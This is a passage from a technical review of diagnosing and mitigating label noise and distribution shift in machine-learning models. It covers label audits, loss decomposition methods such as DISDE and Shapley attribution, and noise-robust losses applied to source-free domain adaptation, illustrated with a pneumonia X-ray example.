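The average scores single out World B, and the laboratory tests single out World A. Together they distinguish all three worlds without retraining. When both causes are present, these measurements don't show how much of the loss each cause produced.

### Comparing unlabelled inputs

Besides comparing averages, a developer can train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and check whether it does better than guessing. This needs the source inputs but no labels.

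A large shift in inputs may not hurt a model's performance. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compared tissue images from two outside sites with those from the site where a tumour classifier was in use. Both sites showed large shifts, but the model performed substantially worse at only one. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises shift tests in general for flagging harmless shifts and for needing the training data after deployment.

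The same difference in inputs can also have different causes. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded activity falls if customers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It also falls if a faulty database operation fills in zeros, even though the customers haven't changed.

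They simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without current labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to past customers who resemble current ones, so it assumes that the link between activity and leaving still holds. Optimal transport matches current customers to past ones and reuses their labels, so it assumes that only the recorded features changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

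| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Zeros replaced activity in half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption was true. When both changes occurred, assuming no change gave the best estimate. Leest and colleagues leave out errors in recording labels because these affect only how developers measure a deployed model, but the errors also affect the model itself once someone retrains it on those labels.

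### Auditing labels with a model

Auditing the target test labels can't separate the three worlds, because the labels are correct in all of them. It can rule out another explanation, that the measured loss comes from wrong test labels.

Confident learning, a common automated audit, flags labels that a model's predictions contradict. It gets each example's predicted class probabilities from a model that wasn't trained on that example. It uses these probabilities to estimate how often each true class receives each recorded label, assuming class-conditional noise. If the estimate implies 300 errors, it flags the 300 examples whose recorded label is least probable relative to the most likely other class.

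Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied this to ten well-known datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Five online workers judged each flagged example selected for review, and they confirmed 51% of the flags on average. Error rates averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches, and the rate for ImageNet's validation set was 5.8%. These are lower bounds because nobody checked the unflagged labels. The two ImageNet relabellings that Guo used found about two to three times as many errors.

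Confident learning misses label errors that the model has learned to reproduce. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) report that seven student annotators spent about two years checking all 400,000 scanned pages in a standard document classification dataset. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. In the "letter" category, 31% were wrong, and 84% of the pages that received a corrected label were really memos. A model trained on these labels learns to classify such memos as letters, so its predictions agree with the wrong labels. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 2% to 6%, where the human review found 11.8%.

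Distribution shift causes the opposite problem, because it can make correct labels look wrong. Suppose the target hospital in World B, where the labels are correct, audits them by flagging any label to which the source model gives a probability below 20%. This rule would flag 4.5% of correct labels in the source domain, but with the new scanner it flags 9.7%, nearly all of them correct diagnoses of pneumonia. Removing the flagged X-rays would hide much of the model's failure. Northcutt and colleagues got their best results by first fine-tuning the model on the test set, with each prediction made on an example held out from that training. This adapts the model to the new data but also lets it learn any systematic errors in the test labels.

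Memorisation can also distort an audit that uses a finished model. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image models until they fitted nearly all the wrong labels. Counting the examples where the model disagreed with the label then gave estimated noise rates of 0% to 1.9%, when the true rates were 8% to 58%.

One proposed test uses the direction of the training step each example produces, because memorising a label shrinks the step but preserves much of its pattern. The test flags an example if its pattern fits another class better after relabelling. On CIFAR-10, its estimates ranged from 54% to 96% of the true noise rate. Across 11 noisy settings, confident learning's estimates were closer on average (93% of the true rate, against 74%), but more of its flags were wrong. It also needed four more training runs, which took about 23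 minutes, against 14 seconds for the proposed test.

Li and colleagues' audit could suit hospitals that can't share records, because the source hospital would send only a few numbers per X-ray. But it tends to miss confusions between similar classes, and it can't separate World A from World C. The recorded data are the same in both worlds, so the audit would flag the same kinds of X-ray in each, as would confident learning.

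### Rechecking a random sample

Rechecking a random sample of source labels avoids relying on a model. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the number of labels to recheck for a 95% margin of error $m$ is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For a noise rate of 10%, the numbers are modest:

| Aim | Labels to recheck |
|---|---|
| Find at least one wrong label, with 95% probability | 29 |
| Estimate the rate to within 5 points | 139 |
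| Tell 10% from 5%, with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate | about 220 |
| Estimate the rate to within 3 points | 385 |
| Estimate the rate to within 2 points | 865 |

A sample of 29 labels is too small for most purposes, because a single wrong label shows only that the error rate isn't zero. If about 10% of a sample of 385 are wrong, the rate in the whole dataset is probably between 7% and 13%. The size of the dataset hardly affects this range unless the sample is a large part of it. In World A, where 20% of the labels are wrong, even 100 laboratory tests would find about 20 errors, compared with none in the other two worlds.

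These figures assume that the checkers are always right. If they misjudge 3% of cases, a two-class dataset with 10% noise will appear to have 12.4%, and a perfect one will appear to have 3%. Larger samples don't remove this error, or errors that only become visible across many cases. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated from 16,000 training documents that 8.1% were mislabeled, not counting documents with several valid labels. The full review found 9.0%, a bigger difference than chance would explain. Larson and Leach suggest that annotators who see a whole category notice patterns that a sample hides.

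Adaptive sampling can reduce the number of expert reviews needed to estimate a label error rate. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, audited 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, where payments to landowners depend on the species recorded. To estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence, the usual approximation needed 1,481 reviews, and a formula that makes no assumption about the distribution needed 4,154. Their method needed a median of 603. It predicts which groups of records have the most uncertain labels, reviews more of those, and corrects for the uneven sampling. Its guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, and regardless of when the auditor stops.

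The effect of label errors depends on their direction as well as their overall rate. In the Kenyan data, the submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, and the corrected ones gave 4.94. Direction also matters in World A, where every error is a pneumonia case recorded as healthy. Checking 100 X-rays labelled "pneumonia" would find no errors, while checking 100 labelled "healthy" would find about 29.

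### Labelling target data

With a few hundred labelled target examples, a developer can measure the error directly and compare how the two domains label similar inputs. The clearest shadows are the most informative. If the target hospital followed the source hospital's recorded pattern in World A or C, each of these shadows would have a 60% chance of being labelled "pneumonia", and the chance of ten in a row getting that label would be 0.6%. Ten such cases would therefore distinguish those worlds from World B, but not from each other.

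Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, turn this comparison into a decomposition of the whole loss, called DISDE. Comparing labelling rules makes sense only for inputs that occur in both domains, so DISDE builds a shared input distribution $S$. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of an input in the source and target domains, its frequency in $S$ is proportional to

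$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

An input that occurs in only one domain gets no weight. In practice, DISDE trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, then gives most weight to source examples that look like target ones and to target examples that look like source ones.

Write $R_P(x)$ for the model's average loss on input $x$ when the labels follow the source domain, and $R_Q(x)$ for its loss when they follow the target domain. The change in loss is then the sum of three terms:

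$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}}+\underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed labelling rule}}+\underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new or rare inputs}}$$

Cai and colleagues illustrate the terms with models that predict employment from census data. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under did badly on the general population, mostly because of the third term. Training on people of all ages raised its accuracy on that population from 66% to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented in the training data, the first term was larger, and giving older people more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

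Another model trained in West Virginia scored 70% there and 61% in Maryland. DISDE assigned much of that drop to the second term. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. After they added it and retrained on West Virginia data, the model also reached 70% in Maryland. Occupation would play a similar role in World C, because clear shadows mean pneumonia at both hospitals once the miners are separated from other patients. It would explain nothing in World A, so testing a suspected missing variable is one way to tell a changed population from wrong labels.

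The second term alone can't separate wrong labels from concept shift because it includes both. Cai and colleagues list changed measurement error among the causes of a changed relationship between inputs and labels. In worlds A and C, the model's measured error falls from 26.0% at the source to 22.9% at the target, and DISDE would assign this apparent gain of 3.1 points entirely to the second term. DISDE breaks down the difference between two test results for one model, so it doesn't measure how much better a model trained on correct labels would have been.

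Even World B would look like a change of rule under DISDE, which would split its 7.1-point loss into about +0.6, +7.7 and −1.2 points. The second term is large because the new scanner changes what a given score means. The loss therefore falls mainly on the second term in all three worlds, and only the comparison of inputs distinguishes World B from the other two.

DISDE can still explain why an adaptation method failed. On satellite images, Cai and colleagues found that DANN, the adversarial alignment method, reduced the loss due to shifted features but increased the loss due to a changed relationship between features and labels. The model did no better on the target data than one trained without alignment.

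Newer methods examine individual features or groups. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) keeps the source model fixed and learns a small correction from target labels. The correction shows which features changed their relationship with the outcome. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a small average drop in performance can hide a large drop in some group. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 85% to 83% at a new hospital might fail badly for patients with one disease.

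Their method, SHIFT, works in two stages. An expert first chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss that would matter. SHIFT then tests whether any such group had a loss that large because its inputs changed, and separately whether any did because its outcomes changed. If so, the second stage tests whether a change in a few variables is enough to explain the loss. SHIFT keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so a small sample can leave a long list. Neither method separates wrong labels from a real change in outcomes.

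### Retraining on corrected labels

Retraining the model on corrected source labels completes the two-by-two design, which combines noisy or corrected training labels with source or target test data. Unlike DISDE, it measures how much error the wrong labels cause. In World A, retraining lowers the target error by 7 points. In World B, the checkers find nothing to correct, so the error stays the same. World C gives the same result as World B, provided the checkers don't mistake the miners' scars for pneumonia.

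Larson and Leach ran such an experiment with real label errors. They retrained 13 models on the original and on the corrected document labels, then tested them on the dataset's test pages and on 1,002 pages from other sources. The corrected version also leaves out pages that fit no category. The table shows accuracy on the pages from other sources and how far it falls below accuracy on the test pages.

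| Model | Accuracy on other sources, original → corrected labels | Gap to test pages, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Seven image models | 61.4–71.2% → 73.1–86.9% | 21.6–27.9 → 9.0–19.7 |
| BERT (text) | 86.6% → 91.7% | 5.7 → 4.0 |
| RoBERTa (text) | 88.8% → 92.5% | 3.7 → 3.5 |
| LayoutLMv3 (text, layout and image) | 83.7% → 97.2% | 11.1 → at most 0.3 |

The interaction, which equals the reduction in the gap, is almost 11 points for LayoutLMv3, at least 6 for every image model and close to zero for RoBERTa. Noise and shift therefore amplified each other in most of these models, whereas their effects mostly overlapped when Wang and colleagues added artificial errors. The direction of the real errors may explain the difference. Nearly all of LayoutLMv3's gain came from handwritten pages. It got at most 31% of handwritten pages from other sources right after training on the original labels, compared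 with 93% after training on corrected labels.

The in-domain figures aren't a clean measurement, because Larson and Leach scored the models trained on original labels against the original test labels. About 35% of the test pages also have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, which probably exaggerates the gap to other sources.

Retraining can also rule out a suspected cause. Most pages carry identification codes, and a classifier using only these codes reached 69% accuracy, which suggested they were a spurious feature that would hurt accuracy on other documents. But removing the codes from the training pages didn't improve the image models' accuracy on those documents, and with corrected labels it lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.3 points.

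### Dividing the loss between the causes

People often want one number for each cause, which requires dividing the interaction effect among the causes. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, does this by introducing the causes in every possible order and averaging the loss that each one adds.

In the earlier two-class example, noise and shift together added 23.7 points of error. If noise comes first, it adds 7.0 points and shift then adds 16.7. If shift comes first, it adds 10.3 and noise then adds 13.5. Averaging the two orders gives about 10.3 points for noise and 13.5 for shift. With two causes, this average assigns each one the error it adds alone plus half of the interaction.

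The shares add up to the total, but they don't predict what a repair would achieve. Label noise has a share of 10.3 points. Cleaning the labels would cut the error by 13.5 points without a scanner correction and by 7.0 with one. At the third hospital, where the scanner raised scores and nearly cancelled the noise, the Shapley values are −1.4 for noise and +1.8 for shift. These small values make both causes look unimportant, yet cleaning the labels alone would raise the error by almost 10 points. The four error rates are more useful than the shares for choosing between repairs. Shapley values make more sense as a rough ranking when there are too many possible causes to list every combination.

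*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies the rule to the parts of a distribution shift, such as a change in patients' ages or in how their vital signs depend on age. It estimates the loss for each combination of changes by reweighting source examples instead of collecting new data. This requires that every relevant variable is recorded, that the target contains no kinds of input absent from the source, and that the analyst knows which variables cause which. In one of its examples, a change in $X$ and a change in $Y$ produce the same loss, so the data can't show which one is responsible.

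In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care on data from hospitals in the American Midwest, with some older patients removed, and then applied it to hospitals in the South. Their method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the increase by 36.6%. The method keeps the model fixed, so, like DISDE, it doesn't measure the harm from noise in the training labels.

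Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, used the same approach to separate differences in annotation from differences in image acquisition. Their data were brain scans of 53 patients with multiple sclerosis from four centres, with lesions outlined by seven annotators. They trained a standard segmentation network to outline the lesions and scored it by the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between its outlines and the annotator's. In one experiment, they trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on the others'. In the second, they trained on data from three centres and tested on the fourth.

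| Share of the change in Dice score, in points | Annotation | Image acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Different annotator | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| Different centre | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |

The larger share falls on the intended cause in both experiments, which is encouraging. But the spread exceeds the average in every cell, so the split for a single pair of annotators or centres could look very different. The smaller shares aren't zero, which Gordaliza and colleagues suggest may be because annotators labelled different patients or changed their habits over time. They haven't yet tested the method on data where the true shares are known. The experiment also has no correct outline to compare with, so it can show how much annotators differ, but not whether one of them is wrong or they follow different conventions. It would therefore separate World B from the other two, but not A from C.

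### Monitoring a deployed model

After deployment, the labels needed for most of these measurements arrive late or not at all. According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of medical systems, most methods apply a fixed correction when performance drops, without identifying the cause. The review recommends first checking whether the data have shifted, the labels are wrong or a sensor is faulty.

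*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) sets out a procedure for explaining a decline in the KS statistic of models that score borrowers. It first tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to concept drift. That remainder would also include the effect of any errors in the records of who defaulted. The result could depend on the order of the steps, since the first explanation tested can be credited with effects that come from several causes interacting.

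Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, observe that corrupted data and real drift can look alike to a detector that watches only the error rate. Retraining helps after a real change, but after a fault it fits the model to the faulty data. Their system can therefore retrain, alert a person, or return to the previous model. It retrains only if a detector reports drift, enough labels are available, and performance has measurably fallen. Each new model must pass a trial on live data before it takes over. A separate check of the inputs can catch corruption without waiting for labels.

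The system did not do better overall than simpler policies on 13 data streams. It retrained before a real drift had begun only an eighth to a third as often as a policy that retrains at every alarm, but it had lower net utility (correct predictions minus penalties for intervening) on most of the streams with artificial drift. On the stream designed to test corruption, it returned to earlier models but still did worse than policies that simply retrained. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than that for one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. Finding the cause before acting helps only when a wrong repair carries a large penalty, and these experiments penalized retraining on corrupted data mainly through the errors that followed.

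## Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Instead of spending expert time rechecking labels, a developer can leave the wrong ones in the data and change the loss so that each has less influence on the model. This is possible during source training, where the wrong labels are annotators' mistakes, and during adaptation, where they are mistakes in the pseudo-labels that the source model assigns to the target data. Researchers designed most of these losses for annotators' mistakes, and several work much less well on pseudo-labels.

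### Why cross-entropy fits wrong labels

As a model learns, cross-entropy gives mislabelled examples a growing share of each training step. Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia and the model is 99% sure of it, but the recorded label is "healthy". The probability $p$ of the recorded label is then 0.01, and training pushes the score for "healthy" up with a strength of $1-p$, or 0.99. A correctly labelled X-ray with $p = 0.9$ produces a push of only 0.1.

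Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, point out that this weighting helps when labels are clean, because a low $p$ then marks an example the model still has to learn. When labels are wrong, it drives the model to memorise them. The mean absolute error (MAE), which is proportional to $1-p$ for predicted probabilities, removes the extra weight. Its push is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 for the mislabelled X-ray and 0.09 for the correctly labelled one, so the correctly labelled one now counts about nine times as much.

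### The symmetric-loss condition

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a whole family of losses has the same best classifier with and without symmetric noise. Write $L_k$ for the loss on an input if its label is $k$. A loss is symmetric if the sum over all $K$ classes is a constant $C$, whatever the model predicts:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k = C$$

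The loss $1-p$ qualifies, because the probabilities sum to one and the losses therefore sum to $K-1$. Under symmetric noise at rate $\varepsilon$, the expected loss for an input of true class $y$ is

$$(1-\varepsilon)L_y + \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}L_k = (1-\varepsilon)L_y + \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}(C-L_y) = \frac{\varepsilon C}{K-1} + \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon K}{K-1}\right)L_y$$

The first term on the right is the same for every classifier, and the second is the clean loss times a factor that is positive whenever $\varepsilon < 1-1/K$. The classifier with the smallest clean loss therefore also has the smallest noisy loss. With ten classes, 40% noise and the loss $1-p$, the noisy loss is 0.4 plus 0.556 times the clean loss. For ten classes, the factor reaches zero at 90% noise, where every label is equally likely for every input.

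Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, because its sum over all possible labels depends on the prediction. With ten classes, the sum is 23.0 if the model gives each class 10%, and 61.2 if it gives one class 99% and splits the rest evenly. Confident predictions therefore have a higher loss on noisy data, and at 40% noise the expected loss is lowest when the model gives the correct class 60% and each other class 4.4%. The correct class still has the highest probability, so a flexible model with unlimited data doesn't need a symmetric loss. Less flexible models benefit more from one, since even mild symmetric noise can make a linear classifier trained in the usual way perform close to chance.

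The theorem applies to the average loss over unlimited data. A real training set usually has one recorded label per X-ray, so a network can reach an MAE of zero, the lowest possible, by memorising every label, including the wrong ones. A symmetric loss only slows this memorisation.

A loss needs stronger conditions to tolerate noise when some label errors are more likely than others. For this class-conditional noise, Ghosh and colleagues require that the correct label be more likely than any wrong one and that the best classifier have zero loss on clean data. The X-ray example, in which annotators miss 40% of pneumonia cases, meets the first condition because the other 60% are labelled correctly. It fails the second because the two groups' scores overlap. Minimising MAE there means predicting the more common recorded label at each score, which puts the threshold at 0.805, the same as cross-entropy.

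If the noise rate varies between inputs but the errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, the theorem only bounds the clean loss of the classifier trained on noisy labels. With two classes and a noise rate of at most 40%, the bound is five times the lowest possible clean loss.

### Compromises that train faster

MAE trains badly on difficult data. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, Zhang and Sabuncu reached at most 38.3% test accuracy in 2,000 epochs with MAE, while cross-entropy passed that figure after seven epochs. At the start of training, a model with 100 classes gives each class a probability of about 1%, so every example gets a push of only 0.0099. MAE treats a correct example that the model hasn't learned yet the same way as one with a wrong label.

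Their generalised cross-entropy (GCE) lies between the two losses:

$$L_q = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

Generalized cross-entropy becomes cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0 and equals $1-p$ at $q = 1$. Its push is $p^q(1-p)$. The table compares the three losses on the two X-rays.

| Loss | Mislabelled X-ray ($p = 0.01$): loss / push | Correct X-ray ($p = 0.9$): loss / push |
|---|---|---|
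| Cross-entropy | 4.61 / 0.99 | 0.11 / 0.10 |
| GCE with $q = 0.7$ | 1.37 / 0.039 | 0.10 / 0.093 |
| $1-p$ | 0.99 / 0.0099 | 0.10 / 0.090 |

With $q = 0.7$, generalized cross-entropy (GCE) reduces the gradient from a wrong label to 1/25 of its cross-entropy value when the model gives that label a probability $p$ of 0.01. It hardly changes the gradient from a correct label with high $p$. At $p = 0.01$, its gradient is still four times that of the loss $1-p$, which helps the model learn difficult examples. GCE is also nearly symmetric, meaning that its losses summed over all possible labels are almost constant. With ten classes, the sum stays between 11.4 and 12.9. A truncated version filters out examples with $p$ below 0.5 by giving them no gradient.

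Cross-entropy can also fail by learning too little. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and found that accuracy on one difficult class ended at about 60%, while an easy class stayed above 90%. Even on the correctly labelled images of the difficult class, the network's confidence was only about 0.5. They added a reversed cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the prediction and the label:

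$$L = \alpha\,(-\ln p) + \beta\,(-A)(1-p)$$

Reversing cross-entropy produces the logarithm of zero for every class other than the recorded one, so the loss uses a negative constant $A$ instead. The reversed term is then MAE multiplied by a constant, as *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) also notes, and it is symmetric. It adds a push of $-\beta A\,p(1-p)$, which is strongest at $p = 0.5$, where the difficult class had stalled. Lowering $\alpha$, the weight on ordinary cross-entropy, protects against wrong labels. With this loss, accuracy ranged from 75% to 95% across the classes.

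Any loss that is always positive becomes symmetric when divided by its sum over all classes. This also tends to make the model learn too little, and the usual remedy is again to add a loss such as cross-entropy.

### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

None of these losses uses information about which mistakes the annotators make. If the transition matrix $T$ is known, the loss can use it. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes a forward and a backward correction.

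The forward correction converts the model's prediction of the true class into a prediction of the recorded label, then compares that with the label:

$$L^{\rightarrow} = -\ln\sum_{j} T_{j\tilde{y}}\,p_j$$

A model might give an X-ray a 90% chance of pneumonia when its recorded label is "healthy". Plain cross-entropy gives a loss of $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$. If the annotators miss 40% of pneumonia cases and make no other mistakes, the model's prediction implies a $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 46\%$ chance of the label "healthy". The forward loss uses this probability instead, giving $-\ln 0.46 = 0.78$. The size of the gradient on the pneumonia logit, which pushes the model towards "healthy", falls from 0.9 to 0.12.

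The backward correction multiplies the vector of losses by $T^{-1}$. Here that leaves the loss for the label "healthy" at 2.30 and changes the loss for the label "pneumonia" to

$$\tfrac{5}{3}(-\ln 0.9) - \tfrac{2}{3}(-\ln 0.1) = -1.36$$

A patient with pneumonia gets the label "healthy" 40% of the time and "pneumonia" 60% of the time, so the average corrected loss is $0.4 \times 2.30 + 0.6 \times (-1.36) = 0.105$. This equals $-\ln 0.9$, the loss with the correct label.

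The backward-corrected loss on an individual example can still fall without limit, as it does when the model becomes more and more certain that an X-ray labelled "pneumonia" shows pneumonia. A flexible network can therefore keep lowering the total loss by memorising labels, which *SIGUA* (2018) identifies as a cause of overfitting. The forward loss can't become negative, but memorising labels can still lower it. For the X-ray recorded as "healthy", the forward loss is zero if the model is certain that the patient is healthy, and 0.92 if the model is certain of pneumonia. Zhang and Sabuncu make the same point about any matrix in which correct labels predominate.

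To estimate the matrix, Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they take the input that the network assigns to it most confidently as the anchor point, and use the network's probabilities for that input as the class's row of the matrix. They then train again with the corrected loss. Their results on CIFAR images, with labels flipped to particular similar classes, show how much accuracy depends on this estimate. The table gives test accuracy in per cent from single runs.

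| Data and share of labels flipped | Cross-entropy | Forward, true / estimated matrix | Backward, true / estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% in five of ten classes | 89.0 | 89.9 / 90.1 | 84.4 / 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% in five of ten classes | 53.6 | 87.6 / 77.6 | 74.3 / 66.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% in every class | 63.5 | 68.1 / 64.2 | 53.8 / 63.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% in every class | 17.1 | 68.4 / 15.9 | 36.8 / 18.5 |

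With the true matrix, the forward correction undid nearly all the damage, even when most labels were wrong, but with an estimated matrix it did no better than cross-entropy on the hardest CIFAR-100 task. The estimation method probably explains this. If 60% of beavers carry the label of the next class, say "dolphin", and only 40% of dolphins keep their own label, then the images most likely to be labeled "dolphin" are beavers, and the estimate for dolphins describes beavers instead.

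The correction helped much less with real errors. On the web photographs of Clothing1M, cross-entropy reached 68.9% accuracy and the forward correction reached 69.8%. The forward correction used a matrix that Patrini and colleagues measured from 50,000 images with both clean and noisy labels. Training on only the clean labels of those images reached 75.2%, and pre-training with the forward correction before fine-tuning on the clean labels reached 80.4%.

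### What a better source loss does for the target

A correction during source training can remove only the harm caused by annotators' errors. In the X-ray example, the forward correction with the right matrix returns the threshold to 0, as cleaning the source labels would. It therefore helps at the hospital whose scanner lowers scores and does harm at the one whose scanner raises them.

A better source model also gives adaptation a better start, although the advantage may not last. At the hospital with the lower scores, one round of the midpoint rule for self-training moves the corrected threshold from 0 to −0.43, where the error is 19.7%. From the uncorrected threshold of 0.805, the same rule takes two rounds to get there. The corrected loss matters more when self-training is weak, or when a bad start would send it in the wrong direction.

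In source-free adaptation, only the source hospital can make this correction. The target hospital has to work with pseudo-labels. A loss that tolerates wrong pseudo-labels could repair the damage whether annotators or the scanner caused the errors, so the target hospital doesn't need to know which did.

### A matrix for pseudo-labels

The target hospital can't simply reuse a transition matrix from the source hospital. The table shows four error patterns in the X-ray example.

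| Who assigns the labels, and where | Pneumonia labelled "healthy" | Healthy labelled "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators, source hospital | 40% | 0% |
| Source model, source hospital | 42.3% | 3.6% |
| Source model, scores lowered by 1 | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| Source model, scores raised by 1 | 11.6% | 21.0% |

The matrix for pseudo-labels describes a model's errors rather than annotators' errors, and the model's errors change with the shift. Measuring them on held-out source data therefore doesn't help. In one case, the shift reversed their main direction.

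Diamant, Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore learn the matrix from the target data in *De-Confusing Pseudo-Labels in Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2024). They assign pseudo-labels once, using the source model's predictions and features from Swin-B, a large image network trained on ImageNet. They then train the target model with a forward correction, initially setting the matrix as if every pseudo-label were correct and updating it along with the model.

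As with annotators' labels, many combinations of matrix and model fit the data equally well, including a model that copies every pseudo-label paired with a matrix that allows no errors. To choose among them, Diamant and colleagues penalise the diagonal of the matrix, which favours explanations with more label errors. A second penalty keeps the matrix close to a first guess, computed from how similar the pseudo-labelled groups are. The argument that this method finds the true matrix assumes that the correct pseudo-label predominates in every class. On VisDA, the unadapted source model recognised 6.3% of the knives, so its pseudo-labels would violate that condition, which is a reason to use the stronger network for labelling.

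The method was tested on DomainNet, which contains photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches, by adding it to SHOT, a source-free method that reached 67.3% on its own. The table gives the average accuracy over 12 transfers from one style to another, with two versions of Swin-B.

| Matrix | Swin-B trained on ImageNet | Swin-B trained on a larger set first |
|---|---|---|
| Every pseudo-label treated as correct | 65.3% | 71.5% |
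| Learned | 69.6% | 73.7% |
| True (computed from target labels) | 72.5% | 76.8% |

The learned matrix gained 4.3 of the 7.2 points that a perfect correction would have added. Better pseudo-labels added 6.2 points without any correction, and the learned matrix then added only 2.2 more. The learned matrix also contained errors. On VisDA, it represented knives as a badly mislabelled class, although more than 90% of their pseudo-labels were right.

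A more basic limitation of a single matrix is that a network flexible enough to fit every pseudo-label would reproduce them all, even with the true matrix. This happens because a fixed model always gives the same input the same pseudo-label. In the table above, 99.7% of healthy patients get the label "healthy", against 79% of pneumonia patients. The forward loss on an X-ray with that label is therefore lowest when the network being trained is certain that the patient is healthy. The gains on DomainNet must depend on the target network not fitting every pseudo-label, perhaps because its features differ from Swin-B's and because SHOT adds other terms to the loss.

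### Why robust losses fail on some pseudo-labels

Symmetric losses have a stricter limit, which Yi and colleagues state as Lemma 3.2. It applies to regions of the target domain where pseudo-labels are almost surely wrong, which they had shown can exist. Let $a_k(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ of true class $y$ has the pseudo-label $k$. The derivation for symmetric noise, repeated with these probabilities, gives the expected loss as

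$$a_y(x)\,C - \sum_{k\neq y}\big(a_y(x)-a_k(x)\big)\,L_k$$

If the correct label is more likely than every wrong one, all the brackets are positive. The expected loss is then smallest when the losses for the wrong classes are as large as possible, which happens when the model is certain of the correct class. If some wrong label is more likely than the correct one, its bracket is negative, and lowering the loss for that class lowers the expected loss. With two classes and labels that are wrong 90% of the time, the bracket is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, so the classifier with the smallest expected loss predicts the wrong class.

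Cross-entropy also learns the wrong class in such a region, so the lemma doesn't mean that a robust loss is worse. Yi and colleagues used source models to label the target data of several standard datasets. They then trained on those labels, starting from the source model, and measured accuracy after each of the first 90 batches, which is less than one epoch. Accuracy was higher during the first few batches, then fell as the network began to memorise the wrong labels. Generalised cross-entropy didn't prevent the drop.

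To test whether the type of error was responsible, they kept the same images and replaced each wrong pseudo-label with a random one. The network then took much longer, more than a few epochs, to begin memorising the wrong labels. Wrong pseudo-labels are probably easy to fit because they follow features the network already uses. The network also starts from the model that produced them, so it can repeat them with little further learning.

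Yi and colleagues found that generalised cross-entropy, symmetric cross-entropy and a newer robust loss called GJS all did better than plain cross-entropy on four datasets when they trained on pseudo-labels alone. Adding these losses to SHOT and NRC, two source-free methods, helped only marginally. They suggest that pseudo-labels contain a mixture of errors, and that robust losses handle only those where the correct label still predominates. GJS had done better than early-learning regularisation on ordinary noisy datasets, but it did worse on pseudo-labels.

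### Early-learning regularisation

Early-learning regularisation (ELR) uses the short period before memorisation begins. Liu and colleagues designed it for ordinary label noise. It keeps a running average $\bar{y}$ of the model's predictions for each example, and adds a term to the loss that rewards agreement with that average:

$$L = L_{\text{adapt}} + \lambda\ln\!\left(1-\bar{y}\cdot p\right), \qquad \bar{y}_t = \beta\,\bar{y}_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,p_t$$

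Here $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $L_{\text{adapt}}$ is whatever loss the adaptation method already uses, and $\bar{y}\cdot p$ is large when the prediction and the average favour the same class. The gradient of the logarithm with respect to $p$ is

$$-\frac{\bar{y}}{1-\bar{y}\cdot p}$$

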